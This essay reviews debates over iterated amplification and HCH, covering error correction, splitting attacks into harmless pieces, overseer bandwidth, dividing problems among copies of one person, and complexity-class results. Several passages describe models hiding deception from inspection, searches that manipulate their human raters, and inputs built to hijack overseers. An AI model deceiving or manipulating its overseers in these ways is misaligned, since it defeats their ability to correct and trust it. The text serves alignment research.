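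Transparency means looking inside the model. Christiano compares the developer to aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans pass every test, and the aliens would have to look inside their heads to learn that the humans work out of fear and would stop as soon as they could escape. Christiano thinks transparency could work because a part of a neural network that does nothing during training never gets the chance to become intelligent. A clever malign failure would therefore have to use machinery that is active on the training data, where an overseer can examine it.

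Hubinger combines these ideas with amplification. Each time the developer updates the model that M is learning to imitate, the person, helped by M, inspects M for deception. This overseer is always at least as strong as the models that M has imitated. But M may become stronger than those models by finding a more compact way to do what they do, and Hubinger thinks it must do this for the scheme to be practical. Hiding deception may also be easier than detecting it. He suggests checking the simpler property that M chooses its answers only by how close they are to HCH's, and not by their consequences. A model that chose answers for their consequences might, for example, give simple and less useful ones because they make the reader easier to predict.

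Ziegler and his colleagues tested adversarial training in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They built a filter to stop a text generator from continuing stories with descriptions of injuries, gave people a tool for finding cases that got past it, and trained the filter on those cases. This roughly doubled the time people needed to find a new failure, but was far from guaranteeing that the filter would work. The result is only indirect evidence about Christiano's plan, because people were looking for failures they could recognise unaided, while he was counting on an amplified overseer to find failures that people would miss.

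Christiano never claimed to have solved these problems. In *Prize for probable problems*, he invited arguments that his approach would meet obstacles it couldn't overcome, and suggested one himself, that some important parts of thinking may be too big for amplification to handle. Because he was still exploring the approach, he asked critics to show that a problem would defeat every possible fix. An objection like Yudkowsky's has difficulty meeting that standard, since it mostly shows that the fixes proposed so far are missing or too resource-intensive. But Christiano also wanted a method that *knowably* works under extremely pessimistic assumptions, and critics' failure to prove the approach hopeless doesn't show that it meets this requirement.

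## The objection that trustworthy people can form an untrustworthy whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky's first complaint about iterated amplification, in his 2018 exchange with Christiano, was that he couldn't see how the goodness of the people in the tree was supposed to make the whole tree good. Every person in it may be kind and careful, but if the tree works out something that none of them understands, none of them can tell whether the tree is about to do harm.

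### Good people inside the Chinese Room

Yudkowsky borrows an example from the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room and uses a huge rule book to answer notes written in Chinese. His replies are in fluent Chinese. Searle concluded that the room doesn't understand Chinese, since the man doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole could understand it, but the man would have no influence on what the notes mean. If one of his notes orders dinner, he has no way to ask for the dish he likes. Since a whole can understand something its parts don't, Yudkowsky sees no reason to assume that it will be good because they are.

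Christiano once described to Yudkowsky a tree of people who each work for a single day and pass on the phone numbers of other people, with nobody aware of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He argued that it would not help to employ only good and moral people and let them break the rules whenever they think they should, because a clerk who doesn't know what the symbols are for can't know when her good intentions require breaking the rules.

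Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that takes account of how the slope of the error changes without writing out the enormous table of second derivatives. The workers in his version start the day knowing only arithmetic, are bright enough to understand algebra by the evening, and then stop. He asks how a system of such people could invent the method unless they were operating a computer that runs some other AI. He chose an idea that has no everyday metaphor. A person can grasp second derivatives by thinking of acceleration, but he thinks no similar picture would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in an engineering design. If the tree invents it anyway, the workers have contributed no more than an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine would, and they can't tell whether the tree is using the method for good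 or evil.

The example raises doubts about both ability and safety. If the workers can't invent the method, the tree is less capable than hoped but not dangerous. The safety problem arises only if they invent it without understanding what they have done.

Christiano replied that misalignment comes from optimisation for a bad goal. For example, a hall full of clerks can add up a country's tax returns without any clerk knowing the total. Their ignorance is harmless because the adding involves no search for ways to deceive anyone.

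Yudkowsky described a tree that contains a harmful search. The workers rate proposals by how much they approve of them, and the tree keeps the highest-rated ones, varies them and tries again. He expected that a search much smarter than the workers would find proposals that manipulate them into giving high ratings. Christiano "definitely" agreed that well-meaning people can carry out a misaligned search, and that this leaves the original problem unsolved.

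Christiano and Yudkowsky both think the scheme needs a further premise besides the goodness of its parts. Christiano's premise is that people can add capability without adding a harmful search. Yudkowsky doubts that this can be true of a tree that does anything impressive. Christiano called this a disagreement about how far people can divide up thinking. He wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and then running the experiment.

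Christiano's premise requires a lot of the people in the tree. His *Universality and security amplification* shows how a sensible person could start a harmful search by accident. She asks one copy "What does the user want?" and gets back a description of the user's values. She then asks another copy "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions sound innocent, but the second makes the tree search for whatever scores highest on a description that may be wrong, and the user gets no chance to correct it. Christiano says that the person has to understand which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, and that he is hopeful mainly because he expects researchers to make progress on that theory. Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that trust in the tree depends on a theory that nobody had in 2018, though it doesn't refute the scheme.

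### Selection among messages

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks that a harmful search can arise even if nobody sets one up. A person far down the tree might ignore her question and instead argue that the person at the root urgently needs to know X. If her argument is gripping enough, the person above her passes it on. An exponentially growing tree will produce many such messages, and the people higher up have to choose which to forward. The messages that reach the root will be the ones people feel most compelled to forward, whether or not they are true. This can happen without any bad intentions. It also doesn't require a text that copies itself forever, so limiting the number of calls doesn't prevent it.

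Some invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. In cousin_it's ten-level tree, a message from the bottom level must pass through nine people, including the root, to reach the root's answer. Suppose the billion people at the bottom produce 990 ordinary false alarms and ten unusually gripping ones. If each reader passes on an ordinary alarm one time in ten, the chance that any of the 990 reaches the root's answer is about one in a million. If each reader passes on a gripping one nine times in ten, about four of the ten reach it. The real effect may be stronger, since the readers are all copies of one person, and an argument that fools the first will probably fool the other eight.

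Wei Dai, a longtime critic of HCH who is also interested in it, asked why a tree of copies should have the problems of a human organisation. Economists explain wasted effort in firms and markets using models in which people have different interests, but copies of one person want the same thing, and in the ideal tree their labour is free. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal and weren't trying to take credit from each other, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

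Another participant gave an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The residents trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They then agreed that everyone could do as they liked and would pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. This saved a great deal of time because nobody had to work out what an activity was worth to somebody else, which they couldn't tell from their shared goals.

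Dai replied that hours of tedious negotiation are not necessarily a problem when labour is unlimited. He is right about the hours, but unlimited labour also produces more messages to select from, so it doesn't weaken the selection among them. Wentworth also thinks people tend to reflexively leave out evidence against their own answers, and an answer without caveats is more likely to be passed up the tree.

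Each person could stop the crude version by discarding any reply that doesn't answer her question. A message like "the root urgently needs to know X" would then get no further than one level. This rule would not stop replies that answer the question in a slanted way. Someone in the discussion suggested devoting 90% or even 99% of the tree's work to checking, incentives and training in careful reasoning, a larger share than any human organisation could manage. Wentworth objected that the tree would have to do this work too, and that it seems about as difficult as alignment.

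He was more hopeful about people who can run experiments, because experiments can refute even persuasive claims. He also expected copies of himself to watch for this kind of selection. But he distrusted that expectation, because most people probably believe that a bureaucracy of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and most of them are probably wrong. Christiano also acknowledges the danger, writing in *Universality and security amplification* that patterns spreading through a group may become powerful and pursue their own goals. He thinks his proposed methods for protecting individuals would probably work on groups too, but that the tools for analysing the problem are missing.

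### Dai's doubt about human reasoning

Even if the tree adds no errors and HCH returns what the person would conclude after very long reflection, Dai doubts that this is a good target, because almost everyone is overconfident about morality and many other subjects that matter for alignment. He also cites Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars. Most professional decision theorists apparently say you should take both boxes, which Dai thinks is a mistake. He asked Christiano how a future historian would explain why HCH was a good target for AI even though human reasoning was very unreliable.

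Christiano had partly answered this in his exchange with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine a neural network whose Go moves improve when it runs for longer, but only up to a point. A developer could train a second network to start where the first one finished and then repeat the process, but after a while the play would stop improving. Without an outside score, the developer could not tell from the procedure that this had happened. Amplification has the same limit, because it can only produce what a person could eventually work out. Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting a person think for as long as she likes, but he believes that people will eventually converge on good enough answers, even if each gets only a short time.

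Newcomb's problem is awkward for this belief whether or not Dai is right about the boxes. Specialists have argued about it for decades without agreeing. If HCH consists of copies of one specialist, it will probably produce a very long defence of the view she started with. Christiano could reply that the tree doesn't have to settle decision theory. He expects the small set of reasoning steps on which a good tree relies to capture the process by which people answer such questions, not the answers themselves. That is easier to achieve, but somebody still has to show that the process is reliable, and the disagreement among specialists is some evidence that it isn't.

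### Random errors and shared errors

The tree's ability to correct errors depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose a tree has four levels and each person above the bottom level asks ten questions, giving 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 nodes. If each node has an independent 0.1% chance of error and nobody corrects anything, the chance that all the nodes are right is 0.999¹¹¹¹, or about 33%.

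Now let three people answer at each node and take the majority. A node goes wrong only if at least two of the three do. Writing ε for the chance that one person errs, this has probability

3ε² − 2ε³,

which is about three in a million. The chance that all 1,111 nodes are right rises to about 99.7%. If the three people at a node share the replies from below, this takes 3,333 people. If each of them divides the question in her own way and asks her own subquestions, it takes 83,793. Even cousin_it's tree of more than a billion nodes is manageable in principle, since a majority of seven at each node gives it about a 96% chance of containing no errors.

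These figures depend on errors being independent. Suppose a tenth of the errors come from questions that would mislead every copy of the person, and that these questions are spread randomly among the nodes. The table shows the chance that every node is right.

| Errors at each node | One person per node | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, all independent | 33% | 99.7% |
| 0.1%, one tenth shared | 33% | 89% |
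| 0.1%, all shared | 33% | 33% |

In the middle row, adding more voters barely helps, because they all vote for the same wrong answer. Voting can also increase the error rate. If the copies give the wrong answer to some question 60% of the time, a majority of three gives it about 65% of the time.

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), a mathematical study of how to combine experts' predictions, singles out the same assumption. A weighted vote is the best possible rule when experts err independently and their reliability is known. An assumption about bias is also necessary, but the bias is easy to estimate from data, and only independence is "truly restrictive". Copies of one person are about the least independent experts one could choose. A participant in the discussion with Wentworth suggested making H a team. Using different people would help with personal blind spots, but not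 with mistakes that all the members share, including any common to all people.

Christiano makes the same distinction. He imagines that he might, one day in a million, have an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Two copies of him are very unlikely to have the urge on the same day, so a group can be much safer than he is. But if a clever argument would persuade him to sabotage the work, it would also persuade every copy who saw it. He calls the first problem *reliability amplification* and the second *security amplification*.

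To improve reliability, he suggests that three copies discuss a decision, each propose an action, and then vote for all the proposals they approve of. The group picks at random among the most popular proposals. Two bad copies can defeat this method, but having two is rare. The important case is one bad copy and two good ones, where the method works only if the good copies are better than chance at recognising good proposals.

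Voting is harder when a question has many good answers than when it is a sum. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random from the hundred. If the copies with good answers can't agree on one, the group will still give the bad answer 1% of the time. Long projects are also difficult, because if the group adopts one copy's first step and only she knows the plan behind it, the others can't take over when she fails. The copies therefore have to develop a shared plan before they start. The scheme also assumes that the three are roughly equal in ability, since one malicious superintelligence could probably outmanoeuvre two honest humans.

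All of this takes time that the copies could have spent on the question. Suppose a round of ordinary amplification adds Δ′ of capability and multiplies the error rate by R′, while a round of reliability amplification costs Δ of capability and divides the error rate by R. Keeping errors constant takes log R′/log R reliability rounds for each round of ordinary amplification. The tree makes progress only if what it gains is more than what these rounds cost, which is Christiano's condition:

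Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

For example, if a round adds 10 units of capability but makes errors 100 times as common, and each reliability round makes errors ten times rarer but removes 3 units of capability, the tree needs two reliability rounds to restore its original error rate. It ends up with a net gain of 4 units. If each reliability round removes 6 units instead, the tree has a net loss of 2. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but not certain, that the condition holds. He said that if it doesn't, cascading failures could well be fatal to the whole approach.

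*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, describes a similar method for combining AI models. The method allows for an adversary who controls fewer than half of the models, and its safety guarantee depends only on how much the good models' outputs overlap. When the overlap is too small, the system may decline to answer. The speaker has no method for obtaining good models, and if every model came from the same flawed training, the honest majority the guarantee requires might not exist.

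### Splitting an attack into harmless pieces

Voting can't remove shared errors, so Christiano tries to keep dangerous material from reaching anybody in one piece. He defines an *attack* as a series of messages that makes a person stop cooperating. Suppose questions have a measurable complexity, the simplest attack on one person has complexity kᴬ, and people can keep dividing questions until the pieces have complexity k⁰. If k⁰ is lower than kᴬ, a group can divide every question into pieces too simple to contain an attack. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than the simplest attack on one person. Building a group out of groups raises this complexity again, and Christiano hopes to repeat this step until no feasible attack remains.

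He measures complexity by how unlikely a question is to come up. Let μ(Q) be the probability that someone choosing questions at random, by any method that isn't actively evil, would choose Q. Then

k(Q) = −log μ(Q).

Half the time, the random choice takes another question and picks one of its subquestions. For example, "When did this happen?" could help answer whether an event caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Each possible parent question adds to the subquestion's probability, so a subquestion with many possible parents tends to be simpler than any one of them. If every question has 16 subquestions, the argument works as long as no parent accounts for more than 1/32 of the total probability of all the parents. This means each subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about which parent it came from. Christiano was sure this was not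 the right definition and hoped someone would find a better one.

He also wanted to test whether simple questions are safe. One person who writes a question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people produce two million. If they concentrated on suspicious-looking questions, he thought they could find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as by random sampling, which would make their work equivalent to checking roughly 100 million random questions. He would feel fairly safe if the people in the tree could only see 10⁸ different inputs, and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰. He didn't know where between those numbers the attacks would begin.

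*Meta-execution* is his procedure for doing the splitting. Instead of one person reading a question and deciding what to do next, a tree of people makes that decision, and none of them has to read the question. In Ought's illustration, the tree receives a pointer to "the question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3". Anyone who opens #2 finds only a word that starts with letter #4 and continues with letters #5. This takes much more work, because every step that one person used to take now requires a tree of people.

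Christiano considers a person who fails whenever she sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". If a message contains the phrase, separate copies of her in the tree handle "not", "playing" and "solitaire", and the copies work out the meaning together without any of them seeing all three words. An attacker then has to get the tree itself to show one copy the whole phrase, and randomly varying the wording used within the tree can make this harder.

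A persuasive but false argument is harder to handle, because somebody eventually has to judge it. Copies could check whether conclusion x follows from premises a and b without seeing what the letters stand for, and other copies could then review how they reached their verdict. Christiano worried that an argument might pass every level of review, because the record of how it convinced people would also be convincing, and so would the record of reviewing that record. He couldn't think of a plausible example and wasn't sure that such an argument would be wrong. But if every reviewer shares the author's blind spot, one would expect a false argument to pass without anybody in the tree noticing. He later added a note that meta-execution clearly can't work by itself, although he still considered the general approach plausible.

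A commenter on Christiano's proposals pointed out that an attacker may not need to corrupt anyone. Because the tree can carry out any computation, a question might be designed to make its members run the attacker's program, even though each of them does something sensible. Hackers already attack ordinary software this way. In return-oriented programming, they add no code but make harmless fragments of an existing program run in a harmful order. William Saunders added that smaller messages may make the problem worse, because people who see less are less able to notice the attack. This is Yudkowsky's objection again, since meta-execution protects each person by limiting how much she understands of what the tree is doing.

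### An overseer who can read only a few words

Saunders describes two kinds of overseer that people often confuse. A *high-bandwidth* overseer reads as much as she can in her 15 minutes or her day, and uses everything she knows. A *low-bandwidth* overseer sees only messages from a fixed, finite set, small enough for a team to check for attacks. He worked out what Christiano's two numbers would let her see at once:

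| | 10⁸ possible messages | 10³⁰ possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any phrase from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any string of lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Picture with 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Since the set of possible messages is finite, a developer could record the overseer's reply to each one and then replace her with the record. The tree would then consist of repeated calls to a lookup table. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a lookup table could do some task this way should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

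Christiano accepts that such an "impoverished overseer", as he calls her, loses abilities. A good translator relies on a feel for French that she can't explain and can't use without seeing the whole sentence. If each copy sees only a few words, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the system may have no knowledge of French and recommend a dictionary. Christiano thinks the impoverished overseer may be good enough if the system learns to make safe use of outside sources, including human translators. The system would then have to decide how far to trust those sources, which he acknowledges involves weighing benefits against risks.

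Dai argues that the loss extends to the qualities that were supposed to make the system safe. To be helpful, a person needs a sense of what people are like, a picture of the particular user, and judgement about when to ask and when to act. Most of this is as hard to explain as a feel for French. He expects a system that learns to be helpful from small pieces to be too literal and to lack common sense about what the user wants. It might acquire these qualities later from outside, but until then the safety of the tree depends on an overseer who lacks them.

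Saunders came to a similar view. An AI system with a high-bandwidth overseer learns from people how to reason, whereas with a low-bandwidth overseer, people first have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the system learns the result. They have to know before training starts how to divide tasks into tiny pieces safely, and how to handle difficult philosophical questions that way. A high-bandwidth overseer could at least work on some of this during training.

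He also warns against counting evidence twice. The attractive idea of a thoughtful person consulting other thoughtful people describes the high-bandwidth version, but Christiano's confidence that the approach could scale applies mostly to the low-bandwidth version. Someone impressed by both will trust the scheme more than either justifies. Christiano does think that a developer might use the high-bandwidth version safely, even if the overseer herself is open to attack, by testing and inspecting the trained model for rare failures, though it is uncertain whether those methods would succeed.

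### Reflection and universality

The other way to deal with ignorance of the whole is to let people in the tree see the whole tree. Ought calls this *reflection*. A person can give a command that turns the entire tree of questions and answers into data, then ask copies about it. In the photo app review, where every copy correctly reported that her function was harmless, someone with access to the record could ask whether anyone had checked what passes between functions. Ought also suggests keeping every workspace open after its owner has replied, so that later workers can improve it and send the correction up the tree.

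Ought recognises that reflection has a bootstrapping problem. Nobody can read the record of a large tree in 15 minutes, so copies have to examine it in pieces, and they may miss a pattern for the same reason the original workers did. A tree that could reason reliably about large computations could use reflection to repair itself, but it may need the repair before it can reason about them reliably. Reflection is more useful for faults that one person can describe, such as a missing subquestion, because each copy then knows what to look for.

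Christiano's answer to how much the overseer would have to learn from such an examination was *universality*. At first he mainly meant that enough copies of the overseer, working together, could reach any level of intelligence. In 2019 he tried to formalise a more demanding idea, that the overseer should know whatever any part of the computation knows. By the condition described earlier, an overseer knows everything useful that one model knows if an onlooker who sees both sets of estimates gives no extra weight to the model's. Universality requires the overseer to meet such a condition for every computation she might have to supervise, including unplanned ones that arise inside the tree.

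A computation can contain information without stating it in sentences. Suppose one branch of the tree keeps producing bridge designs that pass every test but collapse after ten years. If its choices depend on when each bridge will fail, the branch contains information about the collapse, even if nobody working in it has thought about the collapse. A universal overseer who asked how long a bridge would last would get an answer that used that information.

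This would answer Yudkowsky's argument without requiring any individual to understand Hessian-free optimisation, because the people in charge could find out, by asking, anything the tree might use against them. But the definition doesn't explain how to give the overseer this ability. The man in Searle's room lacks it. His notes contain all the information about the dinner order, but no question he could ask in English would get that information out of them.

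## The objection that people cannot divide hard problems well

A tree of honest, careful people is little use if they can't split a hard question into parts that each of them can handle. John Wentworth thinks people are bad at this. His main evidence, in a 2022 post, was that anyone who has done intellectual work at a company with more than a dozen employees has seen the problem. He labelled the post an uncharitable rant, meant to convey his gut feelings and not his considered opinion, but he defended much of it in the comments.

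### Evidence from companies

Wentworth calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy. Supporters of HCH expect it to do better than a real bureaucracy because the copies only want to help and have no office politics. He replies that most real bureaucrats are also decent people trying to help. He thinks organisations lack coordination and good *interfaces*, boundaries that let people on one side of a job work without knowing much about the other side. An assembly line has good interfaces, since the worker who fits the windscreen doesn't need to know how the engine works. Wentworth accepts that assembly lines and competitive markets divide work well, and he is more optimistic about mathematics than about anything that involves the real world.

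Wentworth's typical bad case is a business owner and a lawyer who draft a contract together. Only the owner knows what she wants, and only the lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects an owner who is also an expert in contract law to write a much better contract than the two of them. He has seen the same thing with product designers who can program and with customers who understand mortgages. People have had good financial reasons for centuries to solve this problem, but he thinks they still have no general solution.

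One commenter objected that these cases are about the difficulty of communicating between different people. Copies of one person should find this easier because they share a vocabulary and most of their background knowledge. But a copy who has spent her day on contract law still has to explain it to a copy who hasn't, so copies in the tree would still have some of the trouble that the lawyer and the owner have.

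An engineer described a similar experience. He said that ten people can design a better widget than any one of them, but they have to explain things to each other constantly, until each understands much of what the others are doing. If 100 people each spent a tenth of the time, he said, the project would collapse. At his last job, he often worked on a project's algorithms, lasers, chips and user requirements himself, although he was not the best person at any of them. Sometimes the best fix for a laser problem was a different algorithm, which someone who knew only about lasers would not have thought of.

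Suppose a node in HCH asks a copy to find an affordable laser that is precise enough for the current algorithm. The copy correctly replies that there isn't one. She can't suggest an algorithm that would tolerate a less precise laser, because nobody told her about the algorithm. The node could ask another copy whether changing some other part would help, but a design with 20 parts has 190 pairs of parts that might affect each other, and some problems involve three or four parts at once.

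Wentworth thinks a few such failures are enough to make the approach fail. A company can concentrate on the work it knows how to divide, whereas a developer who relies on HCH to solve alignment needs people to divide nearly every subproblem that comes up. A single subproblem that they cannot divide without missing a crucial consideration may spoil the result. This standard is slightly too strict, since a person can solve an indivisible problem alone if it fits into her day, and people in the tree who realize they are stuck can report it. The danger is that people divide a problem badly and don't notice.

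### What organisations achieve anyway

Another commenter had the opposite intuition, that groups can obviously do things individuals cannot, often because different people work on different parts. He pointed to the startups funded by Y Combinator, an investor in young companies, whose sale value rises roughly in line with their number of employees. Practically all those worth more than $100 million had over 100 employees. Wentworth answered that success leads companies to hire, and noted that Instagram had only 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. He added that 100 employees work 100 times as many hours as one, and that some of them may each do a very large share of the work. The success of companies therefore shows little about a tree in which everyone does only a small task.

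Someone else in the discussion guessed that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so that 100 people achieve ten times as much as one. He based this on a handful of mostly programming projects and called it a crackpot model. If it held for cousin_it's tree of 1.1 billion people who work for a day each, the tree would accomplish what one person does in about 33,000 days, or 91 years. That is a tiny fraction of the three million years of labour used, but still longer than a career. However, the formula comes from teams of fewer than 100 people who could talk to each other, so it may well overestimate what the tree could do.

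Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought that a tree of AI models has advantages over a company. A company has to teach its way of working to each employee, whereas a developer who copies one model has to teach it only once and can therefore use a much more sophisticated method. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if so much depends on the method, proposals should make it central and researchers should test it on people now. Shah also noted that 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each would approximate a bureaucracy of about 2¹⁰⁰ members, which could use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Shah agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if one already believes that a small tree does at least slightly better than one person, and a medium tree slightly better than a small one.

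Wei Dai's point about wasted effort also applies here. He noted that economists blame it on conflicting interests, which copies of one person don't have. He added that without such conflicts, it would be puzzling that large firms with layers of managers exist, when everyone could work as an independent contractor.

Wentworth drew a different lesson from some of the same economics, that a major difficulty is *credit assignment*, or working out which parts of the work deserve credit or blame for a result. Economists usually treat this as a problem of incentives, but he thinks it is at least as much a problem of information. A factory manager can learn from the price of steel how much other people need it, and she would have to find that out even if they all had the same goal. The participant who described the shared house said that his colleagues also sometimes name a price for staying late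 or moving desks, and that a surprisingly high price can reveal a drawback nobody else knew about.

The person at a node limited to 1,000 calls also has to decide how many to use on each subquestion before she knows which ones are hard or how much they matter. Unlimited calls would solve this, but her time would still be limited, and when two replies conflicted she would have to work out which branch of the tree went wrong. Dai is right that evidence about companies doesn't transfer directly to copies of one person, but the copies' shared goals don't give them the information they need.

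When asked to imagine a tree made of copies of himself, Wentworth said the copies would immediately but politely refuse to take part. He thought they would do fine in something more like a society, with small in-person teams, online forums and rewards for solving problems. So he objects to dividing work into small, isolated tasks, not to copying people.

### A single thinker also divides problems

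Rafael Harth argues that ordinary thinking also divides problems into smaller ones, so people who contrast it with factored cognition are mistaken about where the two differ. Someone multiplying 12 by 17 in her head usually can't see the answer at once, so she works out 10 × 17, then 2 × 17, then 170 + 34. Someone choosing a Christmas present for a friend asks herself what the friend's hobbies are or what the friend has complained about lately.

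Harth compares a person who has one hour at the root of an HCH tree with a person who thinks alone for a hundred years. Both divide the problem and can revise the division as they learn more. He says the real differences are how often they can switch between asking questions and solving them, and what is lost when one person has to explain her findings to another.

He calls the first of these the *alternating problem*. The person at the root has time for only a few rounds of asking and solving, while the lone thinker has time for millions. This matters because good questions often depend on earlier answers. A chess player may have to study several lines before she realises that her opponent's bishop is the main threat, and only then can she ask how to deal with it. Harth's simple model is that each answer increases a person's understanding by some fraction c of what she already understands.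 If she starts with 1 unit, then after t questions she has

f(t) = (1 + c)ᵗ.

Suppose c is 0.5 and the person at the root asks 20 questions. Her understanding grows to about 3,300 units. The lone thinker has to find each answer herself in a few seconds, so suppose she gets only a thousandth of the benefit from each. After 20 questions her understanding has barely grown, to 1.01 units. But she overtakes the person at the root after about 16,000 questions, which at five seconds each take less than a day of her hundred years. Harth warns that real progress comes in jumps, so the formula is only a rough approximation.

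A node could try to compensate by asking a copy which question to ask next, much as Ought suggests first asking which approach to take. Harth doubts that this would work, because the copy hasn't made the progress that would lead her to the right question. Finding the perfect questions should then be about as hard as solving the problem. When Harth is stuck himself, he usually needs another angle on the whole problem rather than help with a subproblem he has already identified.

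Harth calls the loss in explaining the *translation problem*. Copies can share what they learn only through messages. If a subtree works for 1,000 hours, the person at the root reads its reply but doesn't gain 1,000 hours of experience, so she can't acquire an intuition that takes many examples to develop. The subtree may also leave out a side result that matters more than the answer to her question. Harth believes one of the main concepts in his own writing on factored cognition began as a footnote.

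He tentatively concluded that HCH would not be superintelligent without brute force. He gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail to demonstrate something roughly as hard as the hardest exercise in a textbook, using people who don't know the subject and have at most 30 minutes each. Before working through the argument, he would have said 50% to 60%.

The translation problem seems to be the more basic of the two. Ought describes a simple method called *iteration*, in which each person works for 15 minutes, writes down her progress and leaves the notes for the next person. Any number of people can take a turn, so together they can alternate between asking and solving as often as one person working alone. But the method helps only if each newcomer can absorb the notes quickly enough to have time to make progress. Ought ran experiments with people to test whether this is possible.

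### Lists that nobody has to read

Some notes are too long for anyone to read in 15 minutes. Pointers help because a person can open only the part she needs. In one of Ought's examples, the reader of a book sees the first few sentences and a pointer to the rest.

Another of its examples is sorting a list of a million numbers, and here is one way a tree could do it. The root receives the request "Sort #1", where #1 is a pointer to the list. She asks a copy to deal the numbers alternately into two lists, and it returns the pointers #2 and #3. She asks two more copies to sort #2 and #3, and they return #4 and #5. Finally, she asks a copy to merge #4 and #5 into one sorted list, and she returns the pointer to that list as her answer, without having seen any of the numbers.

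The copies who receive #2 and #3 do the same with their shorter lists, and after 20 rounds of halving no list has more than one number. To merge two sorted lists, a copy opens only the first number in each, so nobody needs to look at more than two numbers at a time. If she sees 7 and 12, she puts the 7 first and asks another copy to merge what is left.

Nodes can also use pointers to refer to people. In basic HCH, also called *weak HCH*, a copy answers one question and cannot be contacted again. In *strong HCH*, a node can send follow-up messages to a copy it has already consulted, and can tell other copies how to reach that copy. In Ought's version, every reply comes with a pointer to the copy as she was at that moment. If @1 is the laser expert before the first question and @2 is the same expert after it, the node can write to either version.

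Strong HCH makes the engineer's problem easier. The node can give the copy who works on the algorithm a pointer to the copy who works on the laser, so the two can exchange messages. Harth agrees that strong HCH helps with missing context, but he thinks his other objections still apply. The algorithm copy needs some reason to ask about lasers, and she still learns only what the laser copy can put into words. A participant in the discussion with Wentworth thought strong HCH could even support the kind of society he prefers if everyone in it reliably passes on the right pointers, but conceded that nobody can count on this.

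Long conversations also weaken the reason for having a person in charge. If the helper is a trained model that is already more capable than she is, she could keep writing to the same copy until it finished the job. The model would then be doing the extended thinking that HCH was meant to divide into pieces, and one commenter asked why the scheme would still need a human.

### Running a computer by hand

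A tree with pointers can run any program because each person can carry out one step of a Turing machine. The machine has a tape of symbols, a head over one of them, and a table of rules, and it is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol under the head, a rule determines what to write, which way to move the head and which state comes next.

In Ought's construction for simulating a Turing machine, each person receives the state, the symbol under the head, and pointers to the tape on the left and right, so the tape can be any length. She looks up the rule, makes the change and asks a copy of herself to continue from the new position. When the machine stops, each copy returns the result to the one who asked.

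For example, a simple machine can add one to a binary number. It starts at the right-hand end. If the symbol is 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If the symbol is 0, it writes 1 and stops. The table shows what happens when the tape contains 1011, which is eleven in binary.

| Person | Symbol she sees | Symbol she writes | Tape afterwards | What she does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1010 | Asks a copy to continue one place to the left |
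| Second | 1 | 0 | 1000 | Asks a copy to continue one place to the left |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 1100 | Reports that the machine has stopped |

The result is 1100, or twelve. None of the three people needs to know that the machine is adding, or even that the symbols stand for a number. A longer table of rules gives a universal machine, which can run any program on its tape, and each person's job stays as simple.

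### How far each scheme can reach

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced a way to measure the most a supervision scheme could achieve. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, which means that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. If this judge checks supplied solutions directly, it can handle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. If two models argue opposite sides before the judge and both argue as well as possible, it can get correct answers to any problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

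Evan Hubinger extended this approach to other schemes in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He assumes that the person can reliably solve any problem in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, and nothing beyond it. During training, she can also consult the model, which can be arbitrarily powerful. A scheme *accesses* a class if, for every problem in the class, she has a polynomial-time strategy that would make any perfectly trained model answer correctly. She may be unable to check the answer herself, so her confidence in it rests on knowing that the training was perfect.

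Hubinger first proved that weak HCH accesses PSPACE. In that proof, each person copies the entire tape for the next person, so the tape has to be short enough to copy. With pointers, people no longer have to copy the tape, and strong HCH accesses R, the class of problems that some program can solve in finite time.

He corrected the result for weak HCH in July 2020, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. The improved proof doesn't need pointers because nobody sends the tape. The root asks what state the machine is in after its last step. To answer a question about step i, a copy asks for the machine's state after step i − 1, the symbol under the head, and the symbols on either side. Other copies answer these questions by asking about the step before, and so on back to step 0, when the tape is blank and the machine is in its starting state. A computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take a fast computer far longer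 than the age of the universe, but the number of its last step has only 31 digits, so a person can write it in a question. Weak HCH therefore accesses EXP, the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time.

The corrected list also covers several related schemes:

| Class | Problems in the class | Schemes that access at least this class |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Imitating the person alone |
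| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory | Debate |
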